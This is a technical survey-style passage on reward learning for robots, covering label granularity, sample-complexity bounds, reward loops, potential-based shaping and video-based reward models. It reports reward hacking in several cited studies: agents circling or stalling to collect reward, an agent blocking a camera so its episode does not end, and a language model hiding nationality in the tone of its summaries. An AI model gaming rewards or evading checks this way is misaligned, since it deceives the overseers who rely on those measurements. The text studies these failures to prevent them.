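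Before choosing, a designer can check whether quality is steady within segments by cutting a sample of the rated segments in half and having people compare the halves separately. If both halves usually get the same verdict as the whole, quality is steady and whole-segment weights should work. If the verdicts often differ, training with a single weight per segment would lead the policy to copy mistakes, and the designer can use the ratings of the halves to start dividing the credit.

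## How much more data whole-sequence labels require

Asking people to rate each half of a segment doubles their work, and rating every step multiplies it many times over. Whether finer labels are worth the extra work depends on how many whole-sequence labels would achieve the same result. Theorists have worked this out for several idealised settings. The answer depends on what the labels are for, because learning a good policy can be easy even when recovering the reward of every step is impossible.

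Suppose a magnetic gripper snaps onto the drawer handle whenever it gets close. No policy can approach the handle without gripping it, so labels can't separate the rewards for the two steps. But every policy gets the same return whether the reward is 0.1 for approaching and 0.5 for gripping, or the reverse. The division matters only if some policy can approach without gripping, and recordings of that policy would help to determine the two rewards.

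### Learning from one score per attempt

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that collects its own experience and sees only the sum of its rewards after each attempt. The agent estimates the reward for each step by least squares, much as Novoseller and colleagues did for comparisons, but uses scores instead of wins and losses. It also tracks the uncertainty in each policy's total return and favours policies whose return might be high.

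With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per attempt, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ attempts grows at most as $SAH\sqrt{K}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the bound on the average shortfall per attempt halves when the number of attempts quadruples. For 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound on the average falls to 1 after a million attempts, compared with a largest possible return of 10. This bound assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and can solve a very hard optimisation problem before each attempt. A practical version of the algorithm that draws rewards at random has a weaker bound, and in this example would need a hundred times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

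### Why correct totals can be enough

Robots often learn from a fixed set of recordings, and the main worry is then that the new policy behaves differently from the recorded one. Theorists measure this by *coverage*, $C$, which is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the recorded policy flips a coin between two actions at each of ten steps, $C$ is at most 2 for any new policy. The ratio for whole sequences can be much larger, because a policy that always follows one particular sequence does so 1,024 times as often as the recorded policy.

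Since whole-sequence labels concern whole sequences, they might seem to require the larger ratio. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the smaller one is enough. Their method fits a reward model to the totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward is among $|\mathcal{R}|$ candidates, then with $n$ trajectories the error in a policy's predicted return is at most about

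$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

The proof has to rule out errors that cancel in the recordings but add up under a new policy. Suppose an arm reaches the handle from the left or the right, then pulls slowly or fast. The recordings contain all four combinations, and the reward model's total is correct for each. The errors for "left" and "slow" must then add up to zero, and so must the errors for "right" and "slow", so "left" and "right" have the same error. The reward model could overrate both approaches by 0.3 and underrate both pulls by 0.3, which would make every step reward wrong but leave every policy's return correct.

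The general argument uses the Markov property, meaning that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The recorded policy therefore pairs different beginnings with different endings at every state it visits often. If the errors before such a state varied much, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. So if the fit is good, states where the errors do vary must be rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often. The mismatch between the policies therefore counts separately at each state and doesn't compound over the sequence. A misleading path joined from two recordings, as in Tu and colleagues' example, is possible when data are scarce, but with enough data the recordings include such joined paths.

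The equivalence holds only up to powers of $H$ and only for fixed recordings. Ren and Xie (2026) note in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that Chen and colleagues found problems in which agents that gather their own data need exponentially more of it with whole-sequence labels than with step labels.

### Advantages work as step rewards, but Q-values can mislead

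An experimenter who can restart the robot from any state has another way to turn outcomes into step rewards. They can have an existing policy finish the task many times from the same point, then use the average result to score the step. Jia and colleagues proved that this works if the score is the policy's advantage, but can fail if the score is its action-value function $Q$.

Their counterexample has two steps, for example a grip and then a pull. The grip itself earns nothing. After a firm grip, a good pull earns 1 and a bad pull earns 0. After a loose grip, a good pull earns 2/3 and a bad pull earns 1/2. The existing policy grips firmly and always pulls badly.

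| Behaviour | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm grip, good pull | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Loose grip, good pull | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A robot trained on Q-values would choose the loose grip and lose a third of the possible return. The Q-value of the loose grip already includes the reward expected from a later pull, so the robot is credited for that reward again when it pulls. Advantages avoid this double counting because each one subtracts the return expected under the old policy before the action. Summed over a trajectory, they equal, on average, the new policy's return minus the old policy's. The old policy's return is a constant, so maximising the advantages maximises the true return, however bad the old policy was.

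This requires accurate advantages in every state a new policy might reach. It is also much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot, where someone has to return the arm and the object to the same position for each restart.

### From ten steps to a hundred

Ren and Xie determined the exact power of $H$ in the number of trajectories required. They assume that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and $H$. Each trajectory has one noisy label whose average is its true return. Their algorithm needs about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return. With rewards scaled the same way, the method of Jia and colleagues has a factor of $H^5$. Ren and Xie also proved that no algorithm can do better than $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. The known lower bound for step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

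The table shows the values of these formulas without their constants and logarithms. The last two rows allow an error of 10% of the largest possible return, which is often a more natural target for a longer task.

| Labels and permitted error | 10 steps | 100 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels, error of 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| Whole-sequence labels, error of 1 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 times |
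| Step labels, error of 10% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| Whole-sequence labels, error of 10% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times |

With either target, whole-sequence labels require ten times as many trajectories at ten steps and a hundred times as many at a hundred steps. These figures are useful for comparing how data requirements grow with the number of steps, but not for planning a data set, because with the constants in the proof, the lower bound applies only to errors below about one eight-thousandth of the largest return.

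The worst case also has very noisy labels. The task is a plain chain with two actions at each step, one slightly better than the other, and the label is always either 0 or $H$. With $H = 100$, a trajectory with a return of 52 is labelled 100 with probability 0.52 and 0 otherwise. If the labels were exact returns, 101 suitably varied trajectories would give enough linear equations to solve for the best action at all 100 steps. The extra factor therefore comes from coarse labels, such as pass or fail, and precise scores can require far less data.

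Comparisons between two trajectories have the same leading rate, $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$, but Ren and Xie treat as constant a multiplier that depends on $H$ and on how sharply the rater distinguishes returns. With the usual Bradley–Terry formula and ten steps, the multiplier is about 44,000. When two returns are far apart, the rater almost always picks the higher one, so the answers contain little information about the size of the gap. A less sensitive rater would reveal more about large gaps and less about small ones. Even at the best possible sensitivity, the multiplier is about 460 for ten steps and 46,000 for a hundred. These numbers come from a guarantee, so the true requirement may be much lower, but the guarantee for comparisons worsens faster with trajectory length than the leading rate suggests.

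### When every step has to succeed

Everything so far assumes the label reflects a sum, so each good step raises it a little. Ren and Xie also consider a label that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. In their example, each of $H$ steps has one right action and one wrong action, and the recorded policy picks each with probability 1/2. Coverage is as good as before, with $C = 2$, but only one trajectory in $2^H$ succeeds. All the others get the label 0, however many mistakes they contain.

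For $H = 20$ there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. Ren and Xie's bound implies that after 262,144 trajectories, any learner has an expected failure rate of at least one in eight on some version of the task. The chance that this many trajectories include at least one success is 22%. With step labels, a single trajectory would be enough, because each label shows whether the action at that step was right, and if it was wrong, the only other action must be right.

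The amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly when the recorded policy is better. If the policy chose the right action 90% of the time, about one trajectory in eight would succeed at 20 steps, though only one in 38,000 at 100 steps. The relevant number of steps is also smaller than the number of motor commands. An arm that has to grasp, lift, carry and place an object faces perhaps four decisions that could ruin the attempt, and fewer if it can retry a failed grasp.

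### How far apart inspections can be

A compromise is to label a few intermediate points. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses this for processes such as semiconductor manufacturing, where a final test shows that a wafer is faulty but not which stage caused the fault. Later stages blur the evidence, since good and bad wafers can end up in similar condition. Let $\Delta^2$ be the chi-squared divergence between the conditions that follow a good and a bad step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of this difference that can survive each later step. Telling the two apart from $n$ final results requires roughly

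$$n \ge \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad H - t \le \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

The right-hand limit is the *critical horizon*. With a million results and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 steps for $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps when $\eta = 0.9$. Each inspection resets the count, so inspections should be no further apart than the critical horizon. If all steps blur the evidence equally, even spacing is best. Otherwise, inspections should be closer together where the blurring is strongest.

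Suppose a robot's grip is either firm or loose and switches with probability 0.05 at each step. Then $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$, and 1,000 rated attempts with $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ give a critical horizon of about 22 steps. Running many continuations from the same state has limited benefit. Emadi shows that if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

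But a step beyond the critical horizon may not need inspecting if only the final result matters. Fifty steps after a loose grip, the chance that the grip is firm is only half a percentage point lower than after a firm one, so the mistake barely affects the result. The limit is a bigger problem when later behaviour is poor. A firm grip makes little difference if the arm then pulls at random, so you can't tell from the final results that it would make a large difference to a skilled arm.

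### Do robot recordings meet the assumptions?

The TurtleBot, a physical robot trained with COACH, made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a ten-second attempt has about 300 steps, and in the worst case whole-sequence labels would require about 300 times as much data. In practice, neighbouring steps are so alike that they amount to far fewer separate decisions. PAWS reached 78% success on simulated manipulation tasks with 500 comparisons, far fewer than the worst-case formulas would suggest.

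The guarantees also assume that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent. If a camera image looks the same whether a grip holds or slips, no function of the image can reward the two differently. Tien and colleagues' simulated feeding robot spilled its food for a similar reason. More labels of the same kind can't correct this problem, whether they cover steps or whole sequences.

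The coverage requirement is easier to satisfy if the learning algorithm is cautious, or pessimistic. The basic method of Jia and colleagues needs data that cover every policy the algorithm might produce. Pessimistic versions, including the algorithm of Ren and Xie, need data that cover only the best policy. In the feeding task, the recordings included the expert's behaviour but hardly any spoons behind the patient's head, so they came much closer to meeting the weaker requirement than the stronger one. Even a pessimistic algorithm needs more data when good behaviour is rare. If 5 of 500 recordings show a good technique that appears nowhere else, $C$ is about 100 and the guarantee requires 100 times as much data as it would for $C = 1$.

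Recordings pooled from several people can violate the assumption that a single policy produced all the data. Suppose one operator always approaches the handle from the left and pulls slowly, while another approaches from the right and pulls fast. A reward model could have errors of +0.3 for "left", −0.3 for "slow", −0.3 for "right" and +0.3 for "fast", and still get both operators' totals exactly right. But it would overrate a policy that approaches from the left and pulls fast by 0.6. Coverage looks excellent, with $C = 2$, yet more recordings of the same two habits would never reveal the error. A few attempts in which one operator takes over from the other at the handle would supply the missing combinations.

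## Loops, early endings and stalling: failures that start in step rewards

The guarantees for whole-sequence labels assume that every attempt has the same number of steps. In many robot tasks, however, an attempt may end when the drawer is open or the robot falls over, so its length depends partly on the policy. The policy can also repeat some steps and skip others. Errors in step rewards that cancel over a complete recording may then stop cancelling, and a small error on a repeatable step can add unlimited reward.

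### A constant that the labels leave open

Comparisons of equal-length clips don't fix the zero point of the reward scale, so a learned reward can include an arbitrary constant at every step. Suppose a robot stands five steps from a goal. Each step subtracts 1 from its total reward, and reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the attempt. The robot can also loop by stepping aside and back, or walk off a ledge beside the starting point, which subtracts 8 and ends the attempt at once. The table shows the total rewards after adding a constant to every step.

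| Constant | Five-step route to the goal | One step off the ledge | One lap of the loop | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −15 | −12 | −10 | Walk off the ledge |
| 0 | 5 | −8 | −2 | Go to the goal |
| +1.5 | 12.5 | −6.5 | +1 | Circle forever |

A reward model could learn any of these rows from the same labels. With the constant at −4, the penalty per step is so large that a quick failure scores higher than success. With the constant at +1.5, thirteen laps give more reward than the whole route to the goal, and the robot can always do another. A time limit doesn't remove the problem. If attempts stop after 100 steps, the robot gets the most reward by circling for 94 steps and then walking to the goal.

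Discounting prevents endless circling only if it is steep enough. At $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever in the last row is worth 50 and the route to the goal is worth about 12. At $\gamma = 0.9$, circling is worth 5 and the route is worth 8.6, so the robot goes to the goal.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to an average of zero. This sets a value for the constant, but the labels don't support that value over any other, and any loop of better-than-average steps then has a positive total. It is safer to make every attempt last the same number of steps, so that the constant changes all returns equally. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often use fixed-length attempts.

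### Regret mistaken for reward

If raters judge clips by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by partial return, the designer ends up using approximate optimal advantages as rewards. Knox and colleagues (2023) work out when this causes failures.

With exact numbers, this mistake does no harm. Since no optimal advantage is above zero, the highest possible return is zero, and a policy achieves it only by choosing a best action every time. In the example, each step towards the goal scores 0. Stepping aside scores −2 because it uses one step and makes the route one step longer, and stepping back scores 0. A lap therefore loses 2, as it does under the true reward.

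An agent can learn more easily from fitted advantages than from the true reward, because the advantages show at each step whether the action was good. In a test on 100 grid tasks, the standard Q-learning algorithm learned faster from advantages fitted to 100,000 error-free labels than from the true reward.

The constant also causes problems here. If every number is 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a lap scores −2 + 3 = 1, so an agent that maximises the sum will circle forever. If every number is slightly too low, every loop loses reward and the agent prefers to finish. That suits reaching a goal, but not a task such as patrolling a building, which should continue indefinitely.

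An agent can avoid both errors by picking the action with the highest learned number in each state, without adding up later numbers. It then steps towards the goal (1.5) rather than aside (−0.5), and adding a constant to both numbers doesn't change that choice.

Knox and colleagues used this difference to test their explanation. They predicted that the two ways of using the numbers would give different results depending on the total for the best loop in the task. If that total is positive, an agent that maximises the sum never finishes, so it should do worse where finishing is right. If the total is negative, the agent always finishes, so it should do worse where continuing is right.

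They generated 90 tiny grid tasks. In 60 of them the best policy ended the attempt, and in the other 30 it continued forever. For each task they varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the clip length (one or two steps) and whether the simulated rater made errors, which gave 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the predicted direction. In the remaining two, both agents performed close to the best possible.

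The experiment strongly supports the explanation, but designers can't use it to predict the failure, because Knox and colleagues couldn't say what determines whether the best loop has a positive total reward. All the labels also came from a program that followed regret exactly. Only 7% of runs showed a difference, but the tasks were tiny, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for robots.

### Labelling what happens after the end

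The constant matters because an attempt that has ended earns nothing more, while one that continues earns the constant at every step. Comparisons can determine the constant if they include both finished and continuing attempts. Knox and colleagues treat a finished attempt as if the agent stayed in its final state and received zero reward at every further step. A three-step clip can then contain two steps that reach the goal and one step after the end.

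In the example, this clip has a true total of −1 + 9 + 0 = 8, and a clip of three ordinary steps has a total of −3. Adding a constant $c$ to the ordinary steps raises the totals by $2c$ and $3c$. This changes the difference between the clips from 11 to $11 - c$, so the labels contain some information about $c$. But a rater who prefers the first clip almost every time doesn't reveal much about the exact value of $c$, so the data need many such pairs, including some with close totals.

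In 30 larger grid tasks, these extra steps moved the highest learned number in each state closer to zero, where it should be. They also improved the policies trained on the learned rewards, which had done poorly without them. But the numbers didn't reach zero exactly, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode often remains.

A designer could make the highest number in each state zero by subtracting it from every number in that state. In the 90 small tasks, this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can change the best policy if the raters were in fact judging partial return. Adding steps after the end of an episode is useful under either account of what raters judge.

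### Praise that makes circling profitable

People who rate an agent as it acts can create the same loops without any fitting error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone examined records from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

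If praise outweighs blame, some loop of actions probably earns a positive total reward. An agent that adds up future praise will then prefer the loop to the goal, because reaching the goal ends the praise. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

They tested it with 19 models of human feedback from the car task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They kept each model fixed and trained new agents on its predictions for 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps, with discount factors $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, an agent that never reached the top, and 18 did so at $\gamma = 0.99$. Every model predicted more human reward per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. The agents at $\gamma = 1$ overoptimised the learned models of praise. They performed well at first, some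 for longer than others, and then quickly got as bad as possible.

The trainers had worked with an agent that considered only immediate feedback, so they might have rated a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot in a maze where the goal was 19 moves away, each using one of five discount factors from the start. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose, and the difference between factors of 0 and 1 was highly significant even with seven to ten people in each group. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained a loop with a positive total reward.

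Trainers adapted somewhat. Successful trainers gave relatively less reward when the agent was more far-sighted, and one trainer said that only the punishment key seemed to work.

Loops can also arise when feedback isn't generous overall. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Feedback ranged from a mild shock to a few treats. In one experiment, 39 people each rated 24 separate moves, and their rewards and punishments balanced on average. Yet 36 of them created at least one loop that would be worthwhile for the dog, even by their own judgements of which mixtures of treats and scoldings a dog would accept.

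The loops arose because people rewarded each correct step. A dog can walk up the path, cut back through the garden and start again. It is punished for entering the garden, but it collects the rewards for the path every time. With shocks counted as −1 and treats as +1, one six-step loop earned an average of +1.20.

Ho and colleagues explain this by distinguishing feedback used as an incentive, which the learner tries to maximise, from feedback used as a signal of which action was right. In another experiment, 180 people each trained one of six learning algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated the feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught both types to stay on the path, but could reliably teach only the second type to enter the house.

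Simulated teachers with suitable incentives succeeded with the reward-maximising algorithms within the same number of steps, so the algorithms were teachable. But the human teachers didn't cut their rewards for intermediate steps when the dog began to exploit them. If anything, they gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead. Another group trained a dog that was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback. They reduced their rewards for intermediate steps, but those rewards were still positive after seven days of perfect performance.

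TAMER avoids the loops because it ignores future feedback. This suits feedback that works as a signal, but the agent learns only the trainer's route, not the goal behind it. If something blocks the route, an agent that knows the goal can look for another.

Knox and Stone (2014) preserved some of the agent's foresight by removing the ending, so that the agent can keep earning reward after it reaches the goal. Suppose the robot in the example with a constant of +1.5 returns to the start after each success. Going to the goal repeatedly then earns 12.5 every five steps, or 2.5 per step, while circling earns 0.5 per step. People successfully trained far-sighted agents this way, but whether the method works depends on how the agent learns. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, found that generous feedback caused problems even without an ending if the agent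 updated its estimates mostly for states near its current position.

### Paying for progress

Designers often reward a robot for progress towards success, because a single reward at the end is hard to find by trial and error. What the robot learns depends on whether the reward is based on its current level of progress or on changes in that level.

Suppose progress on the drawer runs from 0 when it is shut to 1 when it is fully open, and opening it fully ends the attempt with a bonus of 10. If the reward at each step equals the current progress, an arm that holds the drawer at 0.9 forever earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Finishing earns 1 plus the bonus, or 11. The best policy is therefore to stall just short of success, and the bonus would have to exceed 89 for finishing to earn more than holding the drawer at 0.9.

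Rewarding only forward movement causes a different problem. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known case of an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified extra rewards that avoid both failures. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, and adds the discounted change in it to the task's own reward:

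$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential counts as zero once the attempt has ended. Over an attempt that starts in state $s_0$, the terms in between cancel:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total extra reward is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. With progress as the potential, an arm that holds the drawer at 0.9 gets 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, which adds up to −0.9 after discounting. An arm that finishes gets −0.9 at once, so the bonus for opening the drawer makes finishing the better choice. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward for moving between states that doesn't have this form changes the best policy in some task.

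The convention about endings is easy to overlook. If the potential keeps its last value when an attempt ends, an arm that breaks a safety limit at a potential of 0.9 and triggers a shutdown loses only 0.009. It ends up 0.89 ahead of an arm that holds still, so the extra reward favours ending the attempt, even by failing.

The theorem also explains why exact optimal advantages are safe to use as rewards. Knox and colleagues show that these advantages equal the true reward plus a potential-based term whose potential is the value function $V^*$. A constant added to every step does not have this form. Without discounting, changes in a potential sum to zero around any loop, while the constant accumulates with each step.

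### What a learned estimate of progress loses

If a progress estimate is a fixed function of the state and the designer adds its changes to a correct task reward, the best policy stays the same however wrong the estimate is. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, these added rewards lead to the same updates as starting with action values that include the estimate, known as the potential. A bad estimate therefore acts like a bad initial guess at the action values, which can slow learning but which experience can correct.

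The guarantee is lost if the learned estimate is the only reward, because the theorem is about preserving the ranking of policies under the task's own reward, and here there isn't one. Applying the formula exactly would give every policy the same return and leave nothing to learn. A designer can let the final estimate count, so that without discounting the total becomes the estimated progress at the end minus the estimated progress at the start. The agent then looks for the state with the highest estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. The simulated hand that only appeared to hold a ball could get full reward this way, but only once, so the damage is still smaller than when every step rewards the current level of estimated progress.

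Loops can return if a network estimates the change directly from two images instead of subtracting two values of one function. Suppose it scores a push forward at +0.20 and the return movement at −0.18. Each lap then earns 0.02, and 50 laps earn as much as opening the drawer. Setting negative changes to zero makes this worse, because each lap then earns 0.20. Wrong predictions of success can also end attempts early. One published robotics method stops an attempt when a model predicts success, so an error can both reward the agent and cut the attempt short.

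Most of the successful applications to robots have used simpler extra rewards instead of potentials, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid. These simpler rewards lack the guarantee and need careful weighting against the reward for finishing.

### Shortening the agent's horizon

Loops and stalling pay only because the agent adds up future rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that motive deliberately. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to choose the action

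$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must give this approval without observing what the action leads to. TAMER also maximises immediate feedback, but Farquhar and colleagues adopt the short horizon specifically to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps.

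In one of their experiments, an agent avoids triggering the end of an attempt. The agent can push two boxes into a hole in a small grid world. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. The designer intends the agent to push in only one box per attempt, so a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going into the hole. But the agent can first block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, earning 2 before step penalties. If this takes 20 extra steps, the agent still earns 0.8 more than it would by pushing in one box.

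Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. They computed the approval from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended. When the approval was accurate, the agent pushed one box into the hole if it optimised one step ahead, but blocked the camera if it optimised many steps ahead with the same approval.

They then added random errors to the approval. Agents with very short horizons now failed to do the task. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera. That horizon would be difficult to find in practice, because a designer who can't detect the hack can't tell when the horizon has become too long.

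The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the approval came from a policy that already solved the task. A human overseer would have a harder job, because they would have to judge each move of an unfamiliar robot.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as one movement of the hand that fools the camera and earns approval. And the approval must not depend on outcomes. In a separate test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, and Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Jia and colleagues' method of scoring a step by completing the task from that point is therefore safe only if the final score is sound, because the completions carry any flaws in that score back to the earlier steps.

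An agent trained this way will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained on full returns, and it won't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that experts at first took for a blunder, played by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. They intended the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

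For a robot, the loss can be more ordinary. An arm whose grip on a drawer handle is slipping may need to let go and take hold again, which briefly sets back its progress. A short-sighted agent will do this only if the overseer approves of letting go.

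## Robots scored by models that watch video

A person can't approve every movement of a robot arm over thousands of attempts, so robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models as judges. The model takes camera frames and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs a score that the policy learns to maximise. One model can score many tasks, and it works on physical robots because it doesn't need the exact positions of the objects.

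### Success, progress and rankings

The simplest versions use a general-purpose model without further training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe one that asks whether the video completes the task and takes the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Such scores often need rescaling or careful prompting before a policy can learn from them. Other researchers fine-tune the model on robot videos to produce one or more of these outputs:

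| Output | Usual training label |
|---|---|
| Success probability | 1 for the last frame of a successful recording, 0 for earlier frames |
| Progress value | the frame's position in a successful recording, from 0 to 1 |
| Ranking | which of two videos follows the instruction better |

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained a separate model for each output. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined all three outputs in one network, *Robometer*, which takes eight frames from each video. To rank two videos, it processes them together, and a separate output gives the probability that the first is better, instead of adding up step rewards as in the Bradley–Terry model. Rankings therefore affect the progress values only indirectly, through the parts of the network that the outputs share.

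In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give each whole attempt a single score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose this scale based on simulated manipulation tasks, where policies trained on learned progress scores improved almost as fast as those trained on the true success signal. A learned yes-or-no success score worked much less well. Scores from 1 to 5 did about as well as continuous progress values, and people find them easier to assign consistently.

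### Time as a substitute for progress

In a successful recording with $T$ frames, the usual progress label for frame $t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

These labels take almost no extra work to produce, because robotics groups already have large collections of successful demonstrations. But the formula is accurate only if the robot gets closer to its goal at a steady rate.

Zhang and colleagues describe several ways real attempts break this assumption. A robot arm may spend a long time searching for an object or lining it up, then finish almost at once. It may undo its progress and try again, while the labels keep rising. If it has to pick up several objects in turn, the first and second picks can look nearly identical but have very different labels. A model that receives only a short clip can't tell them apart.

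Recordings also tend to continue after the task is complete, because the operator stops them late or returns the arm to its resting position before stopping. If a drawer is open after 80% of the recording, the formula labels the open drawer 0.8 and counts the arm's retreat as the last fifth of the progress. To correct this, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each data source and chose a cutoff, typically at 80% to 95% of the length, after which every frame counts as complete. Where the end point varied too much, they used the recordings only for rankings.

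A common test of progress models has the same weakness as the labels. It measures how closely predicted progress correlates with time in successful videos, so a model that merely counted frames would get a perfect score. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, the test gave nearly the same score to two versions of Robometer that differed greatly in how well their final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On videos from new scenes, the version trained only on progress labels had a correlation of 0.93 and the full version 0.94. On Kendall's tau, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the progress-only version scored 0.31. Training on rankings as well raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the data raised it to 0.64.

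### Making failures out of successes

Most robot recordings show successes, so both teams had to produce many of their failures artificially. Lee and colleagues kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, and used a vision-language model to filter out examples whose marks didn't fit. Leaving out these artificial failures raised the average error of the smaller of their two models from 0.85 marks to 1.45.

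Liang and colleagues also paired videos with the wrong instruction and set the progress label to zero. They played parts of successful videos backwards, with falling progress labels, to imitate a robot undoing its own work. They added videos of real failures, which need no progress labels if the model only has to rank them below successes. Their data set has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

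### Results against human rewards

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,831 videos and had people check every label. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.67 marks. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, had an error of 0.91. Accuracy depended heavily on the robot, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 marks on videos of one two-armed robot.

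They then used the models to train a physical WidowX arm on two tasks and compared the results with training on a person's verdict of success or failure:

| Reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human rewards did. The two differed by five successes on the monkey task, but with only 20 trials each, that gap could be due to chance.

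In Liang and colleagues' test on a Franka arm, training with rewards from Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while training with the smaller RoboReward model reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid that error.

Wu and colleagues compared several of these rewards with a simulator's true reward. Their starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training on the true reward raised this to 60.7%, on their own progress model to 58.9% and on Robometer to 57.4%, while training on RoboReward lowered it to 53.4%. The test can't reliably rank the models, because each reward had only one training run and even the true reward raised success by only about five points.

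Poor scores can make a robot perform worse, however. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used progress scores to choose which recordings of a physical robot it should imitate. When the scores came from a general-purpose model without robot training, the robot's success rate at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. With scores from their fine-tuned model, it rose to 62%.

Lee and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos is a good predictor of how well it will train a policy. The two correlated at 0.83 in their simulated tasks. But the models they compared differed a lot in overall quality, and an accurate model can still make one kind of mistake that the policy learns to exploit.

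### Success and wrong drawers rise together

*CriticHack*, published in October 2026, describes such a case. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above starts partly open. An attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the arm fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further.

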